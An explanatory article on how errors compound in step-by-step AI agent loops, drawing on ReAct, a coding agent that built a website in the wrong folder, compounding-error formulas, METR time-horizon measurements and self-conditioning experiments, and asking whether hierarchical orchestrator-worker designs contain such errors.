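# Error accumulation in step-by-step AI agents, and whether hierarchical designs contain it

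## The reason-act loop and the designs built on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, such as commands or searches. Nearly all current agents run the same basic loop, in which the model reasons in text, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and a growing record of the reasoning and tool calls serves as the model's main memory of the task. An early error stays in that record and may also stay in files the agent has changed, so later steps can build on it. Developers generally respond either by making the model review its own work or by splitting the task among several agents arranged in layers, each with its own record. Proponents of layered designs claim that they contain errors, so that a mistake in one part of the task does not spoil the rest. How far this is true depends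 on how errors spread through the loop.

### The loop

The reason-act loop takes its name from ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts with an agent that only acts, repeatedly receiving an observation from its environment and choosing an action. It then adds free text to the agent's possible actions. This text, called a thought, has no effect outside the model and returns no observation, but it is added to the record that the model reads next. A thought might divide a goal into parts, note what a search result contained, or track which part is finished.

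A *step* is one thought, one action and the resulting observation, and a *run* is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task (many papers write "trajectory"). The *context* is the text the model reads before each step. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, executes the tool calls and ends the run.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, write the loop in a compact notation, and it needs only a symbol for the state of the environment to be complete enough for tracing errors. Let q be the task, and let τₜ, aₜ and oₜ be the thought, action and observation at step t. Before step t the context is

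cₜ = (q, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

The model, π, draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on all of this text:

(τₜ, aₜ) ~ π( · | cₜ).

The harness executes the action. The environment has a state s of its own (files, running processes, the folder a terminal is in), and the action changes that state and produces an observation:

(sₜ, oₜ) = E(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

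Finally the harness appends the new material, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, τₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and the loop starts again. It ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

The model conditions on the context c, never on the environment's state s, so the only information it has about the environment is what the observations contain. Its own thoughts also enter the context, so at step 4 it reads a guess from step 3 as text, just as it reads a search result. The harness may label the guess as reasoning and the search result as tool output, but nothing in the format marks which of them is true.

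*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same loop four years later in a commercial product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The first prompt contains instructions, tool definitions, a note on permissions, the current working directory and the user's request. After each tool call, the harness appends the model's reasoning, the call and its output, then sends the whole context to the model again, because each request carries nothing over from the one before.

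The old prompt is therefore an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI designed it this way so that the servers can reuse computation for the unchanged prefix, which makes the computation needed for sampling grow linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the conversation. Even when a setting changes in the middle of a run, Codex where possible appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text. Bolin presents this purely as a matter of efficiency, but it also tends to keep errors in the prompt. Correcting earlier text costs money because the servers must redo the computation from that point on, so a wrong sentence from step 2 is normally still there at step 20.

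Very long runs force some systems to shorten the history. Codex *compacts* the conversation once it passes a length limit, replacing the list with a shorter one. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on research tasks lasting many hours. They dropped the thoughts from the stored history and kept only actions and observations. When the history passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), their system replaced the older half with a summary meant to preserve results, file states and critical errors. Later steps still depend on earlier ones after either change. An action based on a false premise stays in the history after the thought behind it is dropped, and a model that sees the premise while writing a summary may well include it.

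### What the first ReAct agents got wrong

Yao and colleagues proposed the loop as a remedy for error propagation in chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons to an answer without looking anything up. A fact the model invents early on can then carry through to the end. An agent that consults Wikipedia between thoughts has a chance of finding the correct fact.

They tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on more than one Wikipedia article, and labelled 200 answers by hand: 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and for none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors went the other way, at 47% of ReAct's failures against 16%. That category included a pattern the authors saw only in ReAct, in which the model produced its previous thoughts and actions over again and could not get out of the cycle.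 Another 23% of the failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble finding its way back. (Most of the remainder were answers that were right but did not match the official label.)

These percentages are dated, since they come from 50 failures of one 2022 model, PaLM-540B. ReAct suggests that the repetition may have come partly from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The trade-off is still recognisable, though. Outside evidence corrects facts, but a transcript full of the model's own output causes other problems.

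The same paper gives an example of how editing the transcript can change a run's outcome. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, one run failed after the model wrote a thought that contained a hallucination. When a person deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the model continued from there and succeeded. Because this is a single case and the hints also gave the model help, it doesn't isolate the effect of the deletion.

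Researchers later disputed why ReAct had worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its performance in such games to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it does not apply to the loop as a way of building software, which remained in use.

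### A silent change of directory

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated the runs of coding agents that work through the command line. One of their cases shows the loop going wrong with almost nothing else involved. GPT-5, running in a harness named Terminus2, had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder in which the program git tracks changes.

| Step | What the agent did | What the terminal returned | Actual state |
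|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Searched for the repository and changed directory into it | Nothing | Still in the starting folder, /app, outside the repository |
| 6 | Asked git for the current branch and created a new one | Nothing | Still outside the repository |
| 7–22 | Wrote the pages of the site | No errors | Pages accumulate in the wrong folder |
| 23 | Told git to stage the finished site | "not a git repository" | A whole site in the wrong place |

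The likely mechanism at step 2 is dull. The command searched for the repository, took the name of the folder that held it, and moved there. If the search finds nothing, the shell reduces the folder's name to a single dot, which means "here", and moving to "here" succeeds without comment. A change of directory that works also prints nothing. So the observation was the same one the agent would have received had all gone well. (Step 6 is odder, since git normally complains when someone runs it outside a repository, but the published record shows no output there either.)

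In the notation above, s₂ was wrong and o₂ was empty. From step 3 onwards, the context contained a command to enter the repository and nothing to show that it had not worked. The later steps were sensible given c, but they were useless because s was still wrong.

Three things that people tend to run together under the word "error" come apart in this case:

- **A mistake in a step** is an event. Here it was to take silence for success. On the evidence then available the command itself was reasonable, and the fault lay in going on without a check such as `pwd`, which prints the current folder.
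- **A wrong state that persists** is what the mistake leaves behind. It had two homes in this run: the terminal's position and the misplaced files, which belong to s, and the unchallenged premise that the agent was in the repository, which belongs to c.
- **A failed task** is the outcome, when the final state does not meet the requirements.

None of these guarantees the next. A mistyped command that returns an error message may change nothing, and an agent may notice a wrong state and repair it. Solving the task despite an earlier mistake counts as *recovery*. Recovery is common, as most of the successful runs in the same study contained at least one error.

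The *first mistake* is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. The *decisive error* is the one that, in hindsight, determined the run's failure, and it may come later than the first mistake. Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error in this run at step 2 and "lock-in", the point after which they observed no correct recovery, at step 6. They note that lock-in describes only what the agent did. Nothing prevented a recovery at step 7, or even at step 23, when moving the files into the repository might still have saved the work.

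Better tools can prevent some errors of this kind without review or hierarchy. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports a similar problem, in which a coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths after leaving the root directory. The mistakes stopped when the developers made the tool require absolute paths. According to Bolin, the shell tool in Codex accepts a working directory with each call. If the harness supplies that directory explicitly every time, a silent `cd` can cause fewer errors.

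### Reflection, fresh contexts and summaries

Tool design only covers errors that somebody foresaw. For the rest, the simplest response is to keep the loop and add *reflection*, in which the model reviews its own earlier steps in order to correct them. In the directory case, if the agent had paused at step 5 to ask whether it was really in the repository, it could have run `pwd` and caught the mistake. But the model reviews its work using the same context it worked from, including the premise and the empty output that seemed to support it, so reflection helps most if it leads to a new observation.

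A *checker* is a test, program or separate model that evaluates a piece of work before the next stage relies on it. Anthropic describes two forms. One places programmatic gates between the stages of a fixed sequence, and the other uses one model call to produce an answer and another to evaluate it, in repeated rounds. A one-line script that checks whether the current folder belongs to a git repository would have stopped the website run at step 3, but someone would have had to think of that check beforehand.

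The layered designs change what each model call gets to read. An *orchestrator* divides the task and assigns the parts, and a *worker* carries out one part. (Vendors often write "main agent" and "subagent".) The instructions that the orchestrator gives a worker are the *brief*. For the orchestrator, delegation is one more tool call. It writes a brief b as its action, and the worker starts a loop of its own whose context begins with b and contains nothing of cₜ. When the worker finishes, it writes a report r, and the orchestrator receives

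oₜ = r.

The worker's steps occupy a single observation in the orchestrator's context, however many there were. In Lan and colleagues' system, the worker is a fresh call to the same model as the orchestrator, and workers cannot delegate further.

This arrangement combines two design choices that are supported by different arguments. *Subtask isolation* limits what each worker receives by running its part in a fresh context, without the history of the other parts. *Summary-only hand-off* limits what the worker returns to a short report, without the record of its steps. A system could have one without the other, for example by starting workers afresh and returning their full logs, but commercial harnesses tend to combine them. Anthropic's developer documentation specifies that each subagent runs in a fresh conversation and that only its final message reaches the parent. *MS-Eval* (2026) lists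 Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support delegation to workers with isolated contexts.

Developers justify these designs mostly as a way to save space in the context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends a worker when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or logs. Lan and colleagues even classify their system as context management for a single agent, with the brief and the report as a more sophisticated form of compression. *MS-Eval* also cites speed, since workers can run in parallel, and the hope that a less cluttered context leads to better decisions. The further claim that these designs keep errors from spreading holds only if errors travel mainly through the context and if the brief and the report leave them out.

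Isolation has drawbacks even when everything goes well. Workers cannot see the main context, so the orchestrator often has to repeat the same information across briefs, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out. Lan and colleagues found that workers given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate confirmed facts. They therefore require each brief to explain why the subtask matters, what the investigation has established, what remains uncertain and which directions it has ruled out. This improves the briefs, but it also lets errors pass from the main context to the workers again, since a false belief can be listed as an established fact. They also warn that errors spread when the orchestrator trusts reports without scrutiny, and they require workers to cite a source for every important conclusion so that the orchestrator can check it.

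Suppose a hierarchical agent had built the website. If one worker had handled the whole job, from finding the repository to committing the site, it might have met git's error message, moved the files and reported success, and the error and the repair would never have entered the orchestrator's context. The design handles this case well. But suppose the orchestrator had changed directory itself, taken the empty output as a sign of success, and told a worker to write the pages in "the repository at /app". The worker would then start with the mistake stated as a fact, and without the empty output that might have raised a doubt. It would truthfully report that the pages were finished. Git's error message would appear later, perhaps in the context of another worker told only to commit them.

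## The arithmetic of compounding errors and its assumptions

In the website run, one unnoticed mistake at step 2 spoiled everything that came after it. The usual argument that such mistakes defeat agents on long tasks takes one line of algebra. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and the task takes n steps, all of which have to be right. The chance that the whole run succeeds is

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

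An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

### From step accuracy to horizon

An agent's *horizon* is the task length at which its success rate falls to a stated level s, usually 50%. To find it, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms, which gives n ln p = ln s and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

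| Step accuracy p | 50% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Going from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% looks like slowing progress on a single-step test, but the horizon grows from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. However, as the table shows, an agent that must succeed 99 times in 100 can manage only about 10 steps, even at 99.9% accuracy per step.

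### What the formula assumes

The formula needs four premises:

1. The error rate is the same at every step.
2. Errors are independent, so one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely.
3. The agent never recovers from a mistake.
4. Every step is necessary.

If the error rate varies, pⁿ becomes a product of different probabilities, and the early steps of a run are a poor guide to the late ones. Say the rate climbs evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the fiftieth. The agent then succeeds about 36% of the time, but someone who had measured only the first ten steps would predict 55%. (Sinha and colleagues did find that accuracy fell as a task went on.)

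If errors cluster, the formula should use the chance of an error at the next step of a run that has had none so far, rather than the average error rate. An agent that averages one error per 50 steps gets through 36% of its 50-step runs without any if the errors are independent. If they come in bursts of five, about 82% of runs have no errors and the rest have several.

Error propagation lowers the success rate only when an agent could still have succeeded after its first mistake. If agents never recovered, the first mistake would already make the run fail, so any further mistakes it caused would not affect the success rate.

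The assumption that every step is necessary is also often false. Agents open files they don't need and try searches that lead nowhere, and a mistake in one of those steps may only waste time. If the error rate is 2% per step and only 10 of 50 steps matter, the chance of success is 82%.

### Adding recovery

Let e be the error rate, 1 − p, and let r be the share of mistakes that the agent repairs before they do lasting harm. Only the unrepaired mistakes count against the run, so

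P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

| Mistakes repaired (e = 2%) | Success over 50 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 34 steps |
| Half | 61% | 69 steps |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 346 steps |

Repairing nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Developers can therefore lengthen a model's horizon without improving its accuracy, by making mistakes easier to notice and undo. Later sections report how often real agents repair their mistakes.

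The formula doesn't count the steps spent on repairs, but even if each repair took five extra steps, the 90% in the last row would drop by less than a percentage point. The formula also leaves out when a repair happens, which matters more because an early repair, as in the website run, can take far less work than a late one.

If every mistake stays repairable throughout a run, the probability of success need not decay towards zero. Suppose that at each step an agent in a correct state goes wrong with probability e, and an agent in a wrong state finds and fixes the problem with probability q. The probability of being in a correct state then settles at q / (e + q). With e = 2% and q = 10%, that is 83%, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, success again decays exponentially, but the relevant error rate is the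 rate of those mistakes alone.

### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula in 2023 against autoregressive language models in general. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an informal reply, describes such models as applying one fixed function repeatedly, each time turning the latest tokens into a probability distribution for the next. LeCun's unit is the token, whereas an agent's step may contain hundreds of tokens. If every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun argued that training can make e smaller, but that only a different kind of model would remove the problem. His slide, as reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence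 of errors".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether its assumptions hold for trained models that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output. If a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits such systems better, then (1 − e)ⁿ describes them poorly.

It is also unclear what it would mean for one token to leave the set of correct answers. Many different texts answer the same question correctly, and a model that has written a wrong guess can go on to write that the guess was wrong. Agents can also get help from tools, whose output may contradict a wrong guess.

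The strict version of the argument now looks hard to maintain. If a model writes 200,000 tokens in a run and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula puts e at about 3.5 errors per million tokens. Models could conceivably be that accurate, but it seems much more likely that they make errors more often and that most of those errors do no lasting harm. A weaker claim still holds, that any constant rate of irreversible errors will end a long enough run.

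### Why an imitator's costs can grow with the square of the length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, explains how one mistake can make the following steps worse. It studies programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Their task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters.

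If a mistake had no after-effects, the expected extra cost would be at most εT. But consider a program that has learned to drive by watching someone who never leaves the lane. It has no examples of steering back from the verge. Once a mistake takes it there, nothing in its training limits its error rate, and it may pay the full cost at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t can therefore cost up to T − t + 1. Multiplying by ε and adding over all the steps gives

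ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell state the bound more loosely, as εT². With ε at 0.1%, mistakes without after-effects would cost at most 0.1 over 100 steps, against a worst case of about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the 0.1 and quadruples the 5.

This is an upper bound, and the learner reaches it only if it fails to recover after a mistake. Ross and Bagnell also showed that training a learner on the situations its own behaviour produces can bring the growth back towards linear, provided that the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further loss. A language model trained only to continue human text is an imitator in their sense. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own runs, which gives them practice in situations their own mistakes create. The quadratic bound is therefore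 more a description of a risk in training by imitation alone than a prediction about current agents.

### Measured horizons

The best-known measurements of agents' horizons come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and they express task length in human time instead of the formula's number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its success rate. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

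*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

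Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing a news report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's first study, in March 2025, found a doubling time of seven months. Under the horizon formula, the newer figure would mean that the rate of unrepaired errors halves about every 3.6 months.

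The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

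### Ord's half-life and its revision

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked a good deal like pⁿ. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained them with a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. If h is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. In the web version from Forethought, Ord offers as one rationale that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. For GPT-5 the formula would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes.

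Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard, the chance of failing in the next moment, changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life formula. On short tasks, it does worse than the formula predicts. An agent with a five-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 16 seconds, compared with a little over 4 minutes if the hazard were constant.

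METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord leans towards the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

A falling hazard in METR's data doesn't establish that agents become more dependable the longer they work. The data include success rates on short and long tasks, but not the point at which each run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant error rate of 0.1% per step on half of its tasks and 5% on the other half. It succeeds on 51% of 50-step tasks and 46% of 100-step tasks, though a single constant rate fitted to the first figure would predict 26% for the second. The agent exceeds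 that prediction because it has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 50, even though its error rate on each kind of task never changes.

GPT-5's results look like such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on about one task in 32. So the falling hazard in METR's data is compatible with the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues measured within a task.

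### Human time and the number of steps

METR describes its time horizon as a measure of task difficulty and warns against reading it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a whole program in one go, where a person would build it by trial and error.

The number of steps in a two-hour task depends on the agent. If one agent takes 200 steps and another takes 40, and each succeeds half the time, they would have the same time horizon, but the formula gives unrepaired error rates of 0.35% and 1.7% per step. A newer model's longer horizon may likewise come from fewer mistakes per step, from doing more in each step, or from better recovery, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone.

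Difficulty for AI also does not rise by the same amount with each minute a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR also leaves out tasks that are long only through repetition. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Such a task is harder to divide among workers with fresh contexts, because each needs some of that history.

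## Why one mistake makes the next more likely

A language model has no memory between calls beyond what the harness sends it, so a mistake at step 2 can affect step 30 only if something carries it forward. That can be the text in the context, a belief or plan the agent still holds, or the outside environment, such as a file the agent has changed. All three carried the mistake forward when GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder.

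| Where the mistake persists | In the website run | Would a fresh context clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the context | The command to enter the repository, its empty output, and the later commands that assumed it had worked | Yes |
| Belief or plan | "The agent is in the repository and can start on the pages" | Only if the brief or summary leaves it out and the new agent doesn't reach it again |
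| Environment | The terminal's position in /app and the pages saved there | No, though a new terminal may start in a different folder |

The model rebuilds the belief from the context at every step, so the belief isn't stored separately. It still gets its own row because it can outlast the text it came from. For instance, a summary written at step 15 of the website run could well have kept the belief and dropped the empty output. The environment can also bring the belief back. A new agent that opens /app and finds half a website may assume this is the repository, or it may run `git status` first and discover the problem in one step.

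*CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models compress an agent's history, describes a belief that survived in this way. An agent working on a research question found Emmanuel College, which fitted two of the clues and contradicted two others. It didn't accept the college and kept searching for 31 more actions. Twelve models then each summarized the history up to that discovery, and an agent continued from each summary. With ten of the twelve summaries, the agent mostly failed early, after 2 to 22 actions. The quickest failures followed summaries that put the college under the heading "Answer Identified" or explained away the clues against it. All twelve summaries also kept an assumption the first agent had made up, that the question concerned a gold-rush town.

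In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested a harness that clears an agent's conversation but keeps its changes to the files. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on four difficult bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. In half of the runs, the harness discarded the conversation after three malformed tool calls in a row and restarted the model with the bug report, the current files and an automatically generated list of changes. None of these 20 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without the reset. The reset stopped runs from ending in malformed calls, but the agents then used up their budget without fixing the bug. Wrong edits left in the files may be the reason, but with only one success in 40 runs, the bugs may simply have been too hard.

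### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues ran the best-known test of how the text alone affects later errors. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total and reports the result. The model only has to look up and add, so it needs no plan or outside knowledge, and there is no environment for its mistakes to damage.

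They scored the answers in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* measures only whether the model updated its own previous total correctly. Suppose the total should be 57 but the model has written 60, and the next word is worth −64. An answer of −4 is wrong, but it counts as a correct turn because the model carried over an old error without making a new one.

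The models were Qwen3 and Gemma3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking switched off. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up words or only added numbers. The errors came from combining the two while also keeping a running total.

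Turn accuracy also fell, which a constant error rate cannot explain. The context might have become too long, or the models might have been *self-conditioning*, which means making more errors because their context contains their own earlier errors. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. When the history is fully correct, any decline in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, since the length stays the same.

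Both effects appeared, but only the first shrank with model size. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a downside of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A model that is good at producing the most likely continuation of a text will follow a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

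Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, though, because the context contains none of the model's own errors until its first mistake, and task accuracy counts the run as failed from then on. The effect matters mainly for agents that can still recover. In the earlier example of an agent with a 2% error rate and a 10% chance per step of repairing a wrong state, if old mistakes tripled the error rate, the time spent in a correct state would fall from 83% to 63%.

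### Thinking models and cheaper remedies

The result changed when Sinha and colleagues enabled thinking. Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every earlier answer was correct.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer, whether or not it is the most likely continuation. The harness also removed the thinking of earlier turns from the context, so the model approached each turn more or less independently. Its reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers, and did not need to, because the dictionary and every word so far were still in the context and the model could work out the total again from the start. An agent that is wrong about which folder it is in may have no such evidence in its context,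 and would have to run another command to check.

Gemma3 models given chain-of-thought prompts still got worse as the share of errors in their history rose, so writing out the reasoning was not enough by itself. Their history had to include past reasoning because the models stopped reasoning without it, and the experimenters had to generate that reasoning with a program. The Qwen3 models had their old thinking removed, so the comparison doesn't show whether that or their training protected them.

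Thinking also let models do far more within one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions at once without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its thinking counterpart, did over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. A single turn contains no earlier answers, so these figures don't measure self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues tried some cheaper remedies too:

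- **Self-verification.** A prompt told the model to re-check its previous total before each turn. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed faster. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
- **Majority voting.** Taking the most common of several sampled answers helped Gemma3-12B only slightly, even with as many tokens as chain of thought would have used.
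- **A sliding window.** Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a good deal, and smaller windows worked better.

The window suits this task unusually well because the latest total sums up everything before it, so the model loses nothing it needs. The window also hides old mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. If the last visible total is wrong, the model can no longer work out the right one.

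### From sums to agents

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, searching the annotations for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) resemble self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a search because it can't find a better one, or because the shop keeps returning the same useless results. Nobody tested whether the agents would have done better with edited histories, and Sinha and colleagues concede that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. The percentages are best read as a rough upper limit on self-conditioning failures of this visibly repetitive kind.

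The running sum is also limited as evidence about agents, because nothing in it contradicts a wrong total, whereas an agent's tools often return an error message. Each turn has one right answer and no choice of action. Inserted errors may also affect a model differently from its own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct inserted errors and found that the skill carried over poorly to mistakes the models made themselves. Even when a model caught its own mistake, it often repeated it.

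No one seems to have rerun the thinking test on the reasoning models of 2026, but several studies come close. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation's earlier assistant turns and then asked the same question again. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by 37% on average across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In coding, it fell by 36% after five wrong turns, on problems that each model had already failed once. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, although the experimenters capped its thinking at 2,048 tokens. Five repetitions of a wrong answer to the same question also probably mislead a model more than a list of wrong answers to different sums. The result doesn't refute Sinha and colleagues, but it makes it less likely that thinking models are generally immune to earlier mistakes.

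In tool use, thinking sometimes made a first error harder to correct. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, found that most models improved when thinking was turned on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. Its analysis suggests that some models grew more confident in a wrong first solution as they reasoned, and then ignored feedback. Seed-2.0-Pro was told to make certain calls in parallel, but left one out after reasoning that it had already made that call.

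Error messages may not help much with very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error were in the context. Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the wording of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. Error messages had some influence on the models, but the tendency to copy was stronger. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce it. The part due to copying was smaller in larger models, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

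For large models, the evidence from tool use is observational. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, for 22 frontier models. After a call to a tool that most successful runs did not use, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the usual path too. The first call may not have caused the second, since a difficult stretch of the task could lead to both. An unusual tool call is also not necessarily a mistake.

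### Inheriting an error and making new ones

A model can carry an old error forward without becoming more likely to make new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows this with a 400-step bookkeeping task for Qwen3-8B, with thinking off. One of the model's jobs was to number the records, adding 1 each time, and it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one past answer so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Every later answer was still correct by turn accuracy, because the model kept adding 1 to the previous number.

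A reminder of the true count before each message fixed the problem within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder came from an outside source that had the correct count. A real harness often has no such source, though it could at least print the current folder at every step.

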